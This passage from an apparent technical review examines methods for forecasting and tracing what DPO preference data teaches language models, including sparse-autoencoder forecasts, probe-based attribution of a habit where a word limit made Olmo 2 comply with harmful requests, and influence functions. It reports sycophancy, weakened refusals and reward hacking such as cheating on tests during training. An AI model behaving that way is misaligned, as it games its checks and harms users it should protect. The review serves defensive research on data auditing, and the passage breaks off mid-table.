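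A high R² can also come mostly from a few large changes. Suppose 14 of the 814 feature clusters concern formatting and each moves by 0.2, half up and half down, exactly as forecast. The other 800 move by 0.01 in directions unrelated to the forecast. The formatting clusters contribute $14\times0.2^2=0.56$ to the total variation and the rest contribute $800\times0.01^2=0.08$. The R² is then $0.56/0.64$, or about 0.88, even though the forecast is useless for the other 800 clusters.

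A few concepts with large changes could account for much of the R² on Dolci, because the concepts that stood out in the feature-conditioned results were mostly formatting, stock refusal phrases and the typical tone of an assistant. Recomputing R² without the concepts that changed most would show how well the forecast works for the others, but the paper doesn't report this. The comparison also seems to use one overall forecast for each feature cluster. If so, it is only weak evidence for the more detailed claim that a concept is rewarded in one part of the dataset and penalized in another.

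R² also doesn't measure the probability that a particular habit will appear. To estimate that, a researcher could write down the 50 strongest forecasts before training and count how many came true. Bhalla and colleagues tested four narrow behaviours that the prompt-conditioned pipeline had found, using 100 prompts for each, and all four increased after DPO. For example, the model named the benchmark behind a disguised description 25% of the time, up from 8%. But they picked these four from the high-scoring results because they were interesting, and they don't report how many other forecasts they checked, so the test doesn't show how often the pipeline's forecasts come true.

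### Other prompts and other models

The R² figures come from prompts in the training set, so they could partly reflect what the model learned about those particular prompts. Developers care more about the prompts users will send. The paper reports no R² for held-out prompts. Setting aside some of Dolci before training and sampling rollouts on those prompts would have made the test stronger.

The paper has some less direct evidence that the changes carry over. The team wrote new prompts for the narrow behaviours, modelled on the clusters it had found. It also ran public safety benchmarks, because the feature-conditioned pipeline had found data that rewards compliance with unsafe requests. The table shows the average share of harmful responses on these benchmarks.

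| Model | Preference data | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolci | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Dolci | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Dolci | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Tulu 3 | 7.4% | 19.7% |

The predicted direction of change was correct for all four models, though the last one used a different preference dataset. The same preference data raised the rate by 6 percentage points in Llama but by only 1.2 in Olmo 3 7B, so a forecast of the size of the change would have to account for the model as well as the data. The paper gives an R² only for Llama 3.1 8B, apparently from a single training run. The Olmo experiments measured how training changed the model's safety and general capability. They did not test Goodfire's forecasts, although Ai2's account of the work could give the impression that they did.

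Sycophancy is a harder case. Goodfire's researchers expected DPO on Dolci to make the model more sycophantic overall and were surprised when their evaluations, averaged over 15 tasks, came out roughly neutral. They found little clearly sycophantic data outside a cluster of physics questions. But in Blank and colleagues' tests, described earlier, DPO on Dolci made Olmo 3 7B much more likely to give up a correct answer. The two results don't contradict each other, since they come from different models and an average can hide a large increase in one task. A developer would want to know about this change before training, but the June paper doesn't report a forecast of it, and predictions with an R² of 0.9 across hundreds of concepts can still miss an important one.

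### Using the same SAE for the forecast and the outcome

Bhalla and colleagues used the same SAE to score the preference pairs and to measure the rollouts, so some errors would affect the predictions and the measurements equally. If a feature labelled "bold type" actually responds to any heavy formatting, the method would predict more bold type and the rollouts would seem to confirm it. The R² would be high even if the model had only started writing more tables. A concept that the SAE doesn't capture would be missing from both the predictions and the measurements, so it could not lower the R².

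The safety benchmarks avoid this problem because they don't use the SAE. When the team tested ways of correcting the model's style, it also counted bold type, emoji, tables and other formatting with a simple text search. The paper doesn't compare the change in those counts after DPO with the forecasts, which would have been a good independent check.

It is also unclear which model processed the rollouts. If the SFT checkpoint processed both sets, any difference must come from the text, but if each model processed its own, part of the difference could come from changes in how the model represents the same text. This is probably a small problem for refusal, at least, because the researchers computed a refusal direction from the SFT checkpoint and found that adding it to the activations had much the same effect after ordinary DPO as before.

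Another SAE might also have produced a different list of concepts. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference. Goodfire used 750 million tokens, but more data may not be enough to make the features consistent between SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features.

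In the same body of work, the different features span similar spaces overall, so grouping features into clusters, as Goodfire does, may make the broad forecasts more stable than the individual features. A forecast about a narrow concept that depends on a few features is more likely to be unstable. Training a second SAE and comparing the two lists of forecasts would show how much the forecasts depend on the particular SAE used.

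### Measuring concepts or reading the data

Goodfire argues that a language model reading the dataset "has to guess what will be learned", while its own method can measure it directly. The method does have an advantage in coverage, because it scores every pair on every concept and can add up differences too slight to notice in any one pair. A language model shown a few hundred pairs could easily miss a habit that appears in 0.1% of pairs.

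The method uses activations to predict what the model will learn, rather than measuring it directly. It also relies on a language model to label the features.

The safety results support both sides of this argument. The team found the harmful pairs using Llama's activations, and training on Dolci also weakened the safeguards of two Olmo models. This suggests that the effect comes from the data and that most models would learn it. If so, a developer could audit a dataset once and use it for several models, but there is less reason to look inside the particular model being trained. A careful reader of the same pairs, human or machine, might have noticed that the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

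Some simple baselines would help to settle the question:

- Count how much more often each word or formatting mark appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and use the difference to forecast the change in the rollouts.
- Give a language model samples of the pairs and have it forecast the change in each concept.
- Use the forecasts from another preference dataset, such as Tulu 3's, to predict what Dolci will teach. If they did nearly as well, much of the R² would reflect changes that any preference training tends to cause, such as longer and more heavily formatted answers.

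Bhalla and colleagues report none of these, so their results show that the SAE forecasts work on average but not that they work better than a simpler method. Word counts could do quite well, because DPO pushes the model directly towards the chosen text. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on disputes in the field, mentions the criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis. It also notes that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models with them. AxBench doesn't test forecasts, so SAEs could still be useful for forecasting, but their results on it are a good reason to compare them with simpler methods.

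Language models can also predict some aspects of training. In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 forecast the loss of a pretraining run from its settings and early progress, with an average error of 0.045. Predicting a loss curve is a different task from predicting which habits a model will pick up from preference pairs.

### Why online reinforcement learning is harder to predict

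Goodfire's post opens by promising to predict which behaviours "RL" will amplify or suppress, but the sentence that gives the R² refers to DPO, and that is what the evidence covers. Some researchers count DPO as a form of reinforcement learning because both aim at the same optimum. For forecasting, the difference matters a great deal. In DPO, every response that the model will learn from exists before training starts, whereas in online reinforcement learning the model writes them as it trains. A basic form of the update is

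$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where the average is over responses from the current model $\pi_\theta$. Each update changes the model, which changes the responses it writes next and therefore what it can be rewarded for.

A developer could still forecast the start of the run by sampling several responses to each prompt from the SFT checkpoint, scoring them and comparing the concepts in the high-scoring and low-scoring ones. This might have caught the goblins, because the reward already favoured answers with creature words. It would work less well for a behaviour that is rare at first. If a coding model cheats on its tests in 1 response out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no cheating, and the comparison would then miss it.

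Now suppose cheating earns 1 more unit of reward than any other response, and $\beta=0.1$. By the exponential tilt described earlier, the best possible model multiplies the odds of cheating by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Cheating would then make up about 69% of its responses. Real training may stop well short of that optimum, but a long run samples enough responses to find the cheat and reinforce it.

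Bhalla and colleagues argue that their framework should apply to other kinds of post-training because they have a similar structure. That is reasonable for the theory, since the tilt is the same, but a similar structure doesn't supply the missing responses. They also adapted the pipeline to supervised fine-tuning data, which has no rejected responses, and used it to find a large cluster of questionable fan fiction. They give no R² for that version. Goodfire lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards and online training as future work, with live views of which concepts are growing or shrinking. Live views would help a developer stop a bad run early, but they wouldn't predict its results before training.

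*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Goodfire, lists cases in which curating the data is not enough. These include reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) that appears only during training, and the diffuse kind of sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found. The researchers address these cases by using the model's internal representations to correct it while it trains, in both DPO and online reinforcement learning. This doesn't require predicting when the behaviour will appear, but someone still has to know which behaviour to look for.

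### Checking the result independently

Neither later publication is an independent test of the June forecasts. Ai2's September 2026 article explains the work and quotes two of the researchers, but Ai2 built the dataset and has an interest in showing that open models are useful. Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, and several of them also worked on the June paper. Their main results are about changing what a model learns.

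A replication on Olmo 3 7B would take fairly little compute, because Ai2 has released the model from before and after DPO. Another team could skip the preference training, which usually takes the most compute. It would need to train an SAE on the SFT checkpoint, score the Dolci dataset, and sample rollouts from the two released models on prompts outside that dataset. The team could use the same rollouts to test forecasts from word counts and from a language model that reads the preference pairs.

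## Ranking pairs by their link to one named behaviour

Goodfire's pipelines compare chosen and rejected responses on hundreds of concepts. A developer who suspects a specific problem, such as flattery or weaker refusals, can build a single direction for that behaviour and score every training example against it. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) did this for character traits in supervised fine-tuning. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) extended the idea to preference pairs and to any behaviour that training changes.

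### Trait directions and projection differences

To find the direction for a trait, researchers first have a language model write pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation), one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study answers questions under both prompts, and a judge scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. As in the earlier cheerfulness example, the direction is the model's average activation for answers that show the trait minus its average for answers that don't. The procedure is easy to automate, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used it to audit open models for 53 traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started with 240 traits and five pairs of system prompts for each, then dropped the traits whose prompts changed the judge's scores too little.

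Supervised fine-tuning data has no rejected response to subtract. Chen and colleagues use the answer that the model would have given anyway. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate the resulting score, the projection difference, as

$$\mathbf v^{\top}\left[\mathbf a(x,y)-\mathbf a(x,y')\right]$$

where $\mathbf a(x,y)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ followed by the training response $y$, and $y'$ is the model's own response. Suppose the training responses score 5 on average for flattery. If the model's own answers already score 4.8, the difference is only 0.2 and the data should teach it little new flattery. If they score 1, the difference is 4. The calculation needs only the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can average the scores over several candidate datasets and compare them without training on any.

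Xiao and Aranguri report that Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between how training data projects onto these directions and how models changed after fine-tuning. The method therefore ranks datasets well overall, but it can still fail to separate two similar datasets.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found both outcomes when they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but otherwise harmless answers. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. The training data's scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, computed before training, also rose, so a developer could have used them to rank those datasets by risk.

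The scores were less useful in a second experiment with 12 false facts. For each fact, the researchers made one dataset by telling a model to assert it and another by describing a world in which it was true, then removed these instructions before training. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two had similar scores on all eight traits. The scores reflected that the data was false but didn't predict how much harm it would do. A GPT-4o judge that read the text did even worse, flagging at most 1.2% of any false-fact dataset as harmful. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the scores would work for DPO.

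### A harmful habit in Olmo 2

Xiao and Aranguri started from a fault in Olmo 2 7B, an earlier model from Ai2. The model normally refused harmful requests, both before and after DPO. When the user added an ordinary formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, the SFT checkpoint still refused but the DPO-trained model sometimes complied. Xiao and Aranguri call the added instruction a distractor.

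They measured the habit on 120 prompts of this form from LMSYS, sampling 100 responses to each. GPT-5-mini scored every response from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and they counted scores above 50 as harmful. The rate of harmful responses rose from close to zero at the SFT checkpoint to 7.63% after DPO. A person who labelled 500 of the responses agreed with GPT-5-mini on 90.6% of them. The rate varied widely between prompts. For one request to spread false information, the DPO-trained model complied 95% of the time with the word limit and never without it. The habit was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model, at 25%. Ordinary safety tests could easily miss it, because they usually present a harmful request without an unrelated formatting instruction.

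Olmo 2's preference data has 378,341 pairs, with responses from a pool of 20 language models. GPT-4o graded the responses to each prompt, and Ai2 used the highest-graded one as the chosen response and picked the rejected response at random from the others. Nobody deliberately added harmful examples, but if the grading was like Tulu 3's, a harmful answer that kept to the prompt's word limit could beat a refusal. Tulu 3's grading rewarded helpfulness and following instructions but had no separate score for safety.

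### Comparing the behaviour with each pair

Xiao and Aranguri represent both the habit and the training pairs as differences between activations. For a prompt $p$ to which the SFT checkpoint gives response $r_0$ and the DPO-trained model gives response $r_1$, the behaviour vector is

$$\mathbf v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0)$$

and for a training pair $d$ with prompt $p_d$, chosen response $r_d^+$ and rejected response $r_d^-$, the pair vector is

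$$\mathbf v_d=\bar a(p_d,r_d^+)-\bar a(p_d,r_d^-)$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation over the response tokens at one layer. The SFT checkpoint processes all four responses, including the one that the DPO-trained model wrote, so all the activations come from the same model. The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{\mathbf v_{\text{behaviour}}\cdot\mathbf v_d}{\lVert\mathbf v_{\text{behaviour}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf v_d\rVert}$$

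It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In an invented example, a model's activations have only two dimensions, one for complying with a harmful request and one for following a formatting instruction. The behaviour vector is $(4,3)$, which has length 5.

| Training pair | Pair vector | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
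| Chosen response complies with a harmful request, rejected one refuses | (2.4, 0.7) | 11.7 | 0.94 |
| Harmless request; chosen response keeps to a word limit, rejected one ignores it | (0, 10) | 30 | 0.60 |
| Chosen response refuses a harmful request, rejected one complies | (−2.4, −0.7) | −11.7 | −0.94 |

For the first pair, the dot product is $4\times2.4+3\times0.7=11.7$, the pair vector has length 2.5, and the cosine is $11.7/(5\times2.5)=0.94$. The harmless pair has a larger dot product only because its two responses differ so much in formatting. The cosine does not depend on the size of the difference, so it ranks the harmful pair first. However, a pair with nearly identical responses can also get a high cosine if the slight difference happens to point in the right direction.

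The real scores were less extreme, between about −0.63 and 0.59, with most near zero. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response supplied sexual, crude or mocking content and the rejected one refused. The prompts often contained detailed instructions about tone and format. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response was the refusal, sometimes of a fairly harmless request such as a sarcastic review of a children's programme.

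The researchers averaged the behaviour vector over 150 prompts because a vector from one prompt would be noisy. They had a version of Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and sampled 100 responses to each request from both checkpoints, with and without a distractor. They kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO-trained model with a distractor gave harmful responses. To choose a layer, they added the averaged vector to the SFT checkpoint's activations at each layer from 16 to 26. At layer 20, this raised harmful responses from 0% to 29% with a distractor and had little effect without one. The vector therefore captured the habit of responding harmfully when a distractor is present, rather than harmfulness in general. When they processed the harmful responses with the DPO-trained model instead, the resulting vector raised the rate to only 19%.

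### Scoring pairs with gradients or a judge

The researchers compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the same pairs. One uses gradients and comes from Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, who wanted to select training examples that would improve a particular skill. Let $z$ be a training example, $z'$ an example of the target skill and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one step of ordinary gradient descent on $z$, the loss on $z'$ changes by approximately

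$$\ell(z';\theta^{t+1})-\ell(z';\theta^t)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta^t)$$

Training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$ if the two gradients point in similar directions, but has little effect on that loss if they are at right angles.

A full gradient has billions of entries, so Xia and colleagues train only a small set of added weights (LoRA) on a random 5% of the data for four epochs. They adjust the training gradients for the Adam optimizer, which rescales each update using earlier ones, and compress every gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. The score is the cosine between the compressed gradients, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the saved checkpoints. With a plain dot product, short responses would dominate because their gradients tend to be larger.

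Xiao and Aranguri adapted this to DPO by using the gradient of the DPO loss for each pair. They used the 150 prompts from the probe as target examples, with the harmful response as chosen and the harmless response as rejected. A training pair gets a high score if learning from it would also make the model prefer the harmful response.

In principle, comparing gradients is closer to what training does than comparing activations, but gradients may match because two examples share a format rather than a task. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five benchmarks in seven answer formats to vary task and format separately. Gradients for different tasks in the same format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after correcting for noise, compared with about 0 for the same task in different classes of format, such as multiple choice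 and true-or-false.

Kim and colleagues also examined data that LESS had selected for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and found that answers consisting of a letter were 3.7 times as common as in the full pool. This undercuts the claim by Xia and colleagues that LESS goes beyond surface form, although matching the format can improve test scores. Kim and colleagues studied supervised examples, not preference pairs, but a habit that depends on a formatting instruction is a difficult case for a method that may respond mainly to format.

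The other alternative was to use GPT-5-mini as a judge. It gave each response in a pair a toxicity score from 0 to 100, and the researchers ranked the pairs by the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This method doesn't use the distractor or need access to the model's activations, and a developer can check a score by reading the text. A second version of the judge, which gave credit for following instructions as well as for toxicity, did no better.

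Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing for the probe, $320 for the gradient method and $500 in fees for the judge. The probe took 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Running it on a consumer graphics card instead cost about $10.

These figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 prompts. That step needed $8{,}000\times100\times4=3.2$ million responses, where the factor of 4 comes from two checkpoints each answering with and without a distractor. Scoring them all with GPT-5-mini would cost about $2,100 at the per-response price of scoring the dataset. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge didn't need them, so the judge could be the cheapest of the three for a single investigation. The probe becomes cheaper if the developer reuses it on other data or can find suitable examples with fewer samples.

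### Retraining on the edited data

A high score shows only that a pair resembles the behaviour. To test whether the highest-ranked pairs caused it, Xiao and Aranguri removed them, or swapped their chosen and rejected responses, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The table gives the rate of harmful responses on the 120 prompts, which was 7.63% with the original data.

| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
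|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Gradient (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the habit by 63%, while removing the same number of pairs at random reduced it by 13%. This is good evidence that the probe's selection included pairs that contributed to the habit, though many of the selected pairs could have had no effect.

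The probe was clearly the least effective method at the smallest size, where removing 3,000 pairs cut the habit by 33%, compared with 51% for the gradient method and 54% for the judge. The judge would better suit a developer who wants to remove as little data as possible, because removing 3,000 pairs achieved most of the effect of removing 30,000. The researchers suggest that gradient scores become noisy for pairs that are less similar to the target, while activations still capture the meaning. That could explain why the gradient method did worse at 30,000 pairs, but they did not test it.

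The differences between the methods are also less certain than the confidence intervals suggest, because the intervals reflect variation between the 120 prompts but not between training runs. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave a rate of 8.18% and removing 30,000 gave 6.67%, a difference of 1.5 points. The probe's lead over the judge at 30,000 was only 0.75 points. Several retraining runs for each condition would show whether that lead is real. The advantage of all three methods over random removal is much clearer when fewer pairs were removed.

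Swapping the labels of the probe's top 30,000 pairs cut the habit by 78%. Removing a pair only stops the model from learning compliance from it, while swapping its labels trains the model to refuse. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also cut the habit by 35%, probably because so many wrong labels weakened the training in general. Compared with that random swap, the probe's selection cut the habit by 67%. For the probe's top 3,000 or 12,000 pairs, swapping worked less well than removal. The researchers suggest the model needs a minimum number of swapped pairs to overcome the rest.

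Removal had little effect on general capability. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 72.5% with the original data and 72.9% after removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs. It fell to 68.2% after swapping them instead, but swapping random pairs gave 68.5%, so most of the loss came from reversing so many labels rather than from the choice of pairs. The share of safe prompts that the model wrongly refused rose from 6.8% to 9.2% after removal and 11.2% after swapping. Random edits produced similar increases, and each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Instruction-following scores did not fall.

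Removing whole source models had the largest effect. For each of the 20 models that wrote responses, the researchers calculated what share of its chosen responses was among the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair in which one of the four models with the highest shares had written either response. The best result was a rate of 1.17%, a reduction given as 85% in the paper and 84% in the accompanying post, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.2%.

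That result came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with each of the 150 behaviour vectors and keeps the highest cosine. It can find a pair that closely matches one form of the behaviour but not the average. The ordinary probe selected a slightly different set of four models, which gave 2.33%. The judge's four gave 3.03%, and the gradient method's four gave 3.28%.

The larger reduction may partly reflect the amount of data removed. The four models that the variant selected, two versions of InternLM plus GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B, wrote 92,622 of the chosen responses, nearly a quarter of the dataset. The judge's four wrote only 32,099. The researchers don't report a control that removes four random models of similar size, so it is hard to separate the effect of removing these sources from the effect of using much less data. Even the worst of the four had only 1.4% of its chosen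 responses in the top 3,000, so removing it also discards a lot of apparently harmless data.

### Making the probe predictive

The probe uses responses from the DPO-trained model, so Xiao and Aranguri could build it only after the behaviour had appeared. The study explains a known change and doesn't test whether anyone could have predicted it.

A predictive version would need examples from another source. A developer could give the SFT checkpoint requests for harmful content that include a formatting instruction, using one system prompt that encourages compliance and another that encourages refusal, as Chen and colleagues do for traits. If the checkpoint refused under both, another model could write the compliant answers. The pair vectors would stay the same, because they already come from the SFT checkpoint. The direction would probably still represent the same behaviour during DPO. *Tracing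 Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions from early in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B could still steer the finished chat model.

The developer would then need to turn the scores into a forecast. Averaging them over the whole dataset might not work, because the scores for Olmo 2 were centred near zero. Some pairs taught the model to comply and others taught it to refuse, and it learned to do each in different circumstances. A better forecast might average the scores of only those pairs whose prompts contain both a harmful request and a formatting instruction. To test it, the developer would have to record the forecast before training, along with forecasts for behaviours that the data was not expected to teach, to count false alarms.

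Choosing the behaviour is harder, since few people would have thought to test whether a word limit weakens refusals. Testing many guesses would take fairly little extra computation, though. Most of the computation goes into the pair vectors, which a developer can save and compare with hundreds of directions.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without naming them first. They computed a behaviour vector for each of several hundred random user prompts, measured the cosine similarity between these and a random sample of pair vectors, and clustered the results. In one cluster, the model used more bold type, and a count confirmed a roughly sixfold increase. In another, it gave longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the model now answered. They found weaker safeguards in role-play when they used the same technique on Olmo 3 7B, trained on Dolci.

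The paper presents the distractor habit as something this clustering uncovered. The researchers are more cautious in the post. They write that they first noticed the habit from the format of certain LMSYS prompts, and they do not claim that clustering alone would have identified it. The clustering also needs responses from the trained model, so it can help a developer find an unexpected change only after a training run.

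### Concept Influence and the link to influence functions

Kowal and colleagues show how scores based on a direction relate to influence functions, an older method for estimating how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. The influence of example $z$ on a behaviour $\phi$ is

$$\mathcal I(z,\phi)=-\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z,\hat\theta)$$

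where $\hat\theta$ is the trained model's parameters and $\mathcal L$ is the training loss. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around those parameters. The gradient on the right shows how the example pushes the parameters, $H^{-1}$ corrects that push for the curvature, and the gradient on the left shows how the behaviour responds.

Researchers usually take $\phi$ to be the loss on one test response, which brings in everything else that the response happens to contain. Kowal and colleagues give the example of a violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary influence function pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence replaces the loss with the activation along a direction $\mathbf v$, such as a probe for malice:

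$$\mathcal I_{\mathbf v}(z)=\nabla_\theta f_{\mathbf v}(x_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z)$$

where $f_{\mathbf v}(x)=\mathbf v^{\top}\mathbf a(x)$. For the same answer, the highest-scoring data concerned criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, which was much closer to the behaviour in question.

The formula reduces to a simple probe score in three steps:

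- Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores the curvature and leaves a comparison of two gradients.
- Split each gradient at the layer where the direction lies. This produces a matrix that describes how a change learned from the training example carries over to the test prompt. Replace it with the identity too, which leaves $\mathbf v^{\top}\nabla_{\mathbf a}\mathcal L(z)$.
- Replace the remaining gradient with the difference between the activations for the training response and for the model's own response. This gives the projection difference from *Persona Vectors*.

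Replacing the model's own response with the rejected one gives the dot product that Xiao and Aranguri divide by the lengths of the vectors. Dropping the subtraction gives an even simpler score, $\mathbf v^{\top}\mathbf a(x,y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call a vector filter. The derivation connects the methods, but it relies on rough replacements and doesn't prove that a probe will rank examples correctly.

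Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets in which half the examples contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics. They ranked the examples, removed some and trained again. For malicious behaviour in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The projection difference was competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but was less reliable on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. The simple methods were much faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and 142 with the projection difference, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence.

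The vector filter did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of human-written conversations. Training Qwen2 7B on all of it raised the model's score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for malicious behaviour from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same ability score and a malice score of 0.8. This experiment also used supervised fine-tuning. A subset this small may be enough to teach a base model to follow instructions but not for other purposes.

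The slower methods are an imperfect standard too. Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence scores could find those sentences. The highest-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact.

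Influence scores can still capture something that a reader of the text misses. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), filtering data by influence changed misalignment more effectively than filtering by a rubric based on properties such as wrongness and assertiveness. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a ranking made for one model may not hold for another. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly objects to judges and other external scores because they treat quality as a property of the data alone.

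Kowal and colleagues point out that the fast methods, the projection difference and the vector filter, use only the model before fine-tuning, which is a clear advantage for forecasting. They ran Concept Influence with test responses from the fine-tuned model, so the version that worked best on unfamiliar data needed a training run first.

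## Ranking pairs by how they shift the model's probabilities

The methods described so far assume that training moves a model away from the rejected response and towards the chosen one. DPO doesn't require this, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. In the earlier example, the log-probability of the chosen response rose by 8 and that of the rejected one fell by 12. If they had fallen by 5 and 25 instead, the margin and the loss would have been the same. Both responses would then be less likely than before, so some responses outside the pair must have become more likely.

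*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has three possible responses with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. Changing the probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8 reduces the DPO loss to zero, even though the chosen response becomes less likely and only the third response becomes more likely.

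This is consistent with the earlier result that DPO has the same optimum as reward maximization. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the loss depends only on the model's probabilities for responses that the data covers. A model can match the optimum on those responses and distribute the rest of its probability in any way, so the preference labels alone don't determine what the trained model will write.

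### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Several groups had noticed that DPO often makes chosen responses less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied which responses become more likely instead. The effect is harmless if those responses are as good as the chosen one, but they can also mean the opposite.

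In the simplest experiment, the prompt was a statement and the model answered with a single token whether it agreed. The researchers briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one random prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Notable answers that gained |
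|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "No" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "Sure" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |

The last row has the largest fall in probability, but it is harmless because the model still agrees with the statement. In the other rows, the chosen and rejected answers mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability moved to an answer with the opposite meaning.

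Razin and colleagues explain this with the vectors that a model uses to turn its internal state into probabilities. Each token has one, and training on a pair of single-token answers favours other tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. In an invented model with one dimension for plainness and one for negativity, suppose the chosen answer "No" is $(1,2)$ and the rejected answer "Never" is $(0,2.5)$. The difference, $(1,-0.5)$, has a dot product of 2 with "Yes", at $(1,-2)$, and −0.5 with "Nope", at $(0.5,2)$. Training therefore raises the probability of "Yes" relative to that of "Nope", because the subtraction removes the negativity that "No" and "Never" share, which is most of what made "No" a negative answer.

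### The CHES score

For longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings, which are the activations at the model's last layer. Razin and colleagues summarize this in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\left\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}\mathbf h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}\mathbf h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\right\rangle-\left\lVert\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}\mathbf h_{x,y^+_{<k}}\right\rVert^2$$

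Here $\mathbf h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the embedding from which the model predicts token $k$, given the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the response. Each sum runs over all the tokens of one response. The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which is large when the two responses have similar embeddings. The second term is the squared length of the chosen response's sum, so the score compares how similar the chosen response is to the rejected one with how similar it is to itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

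Two toy pairs illustrate the method. The first dimension stands for refusing and the second for complying. Every response has two tokens, except the rejected response in the last row, which repeats the same content to reach six.

| Pair | Chosen sum | Rejected sum | CHES | Length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
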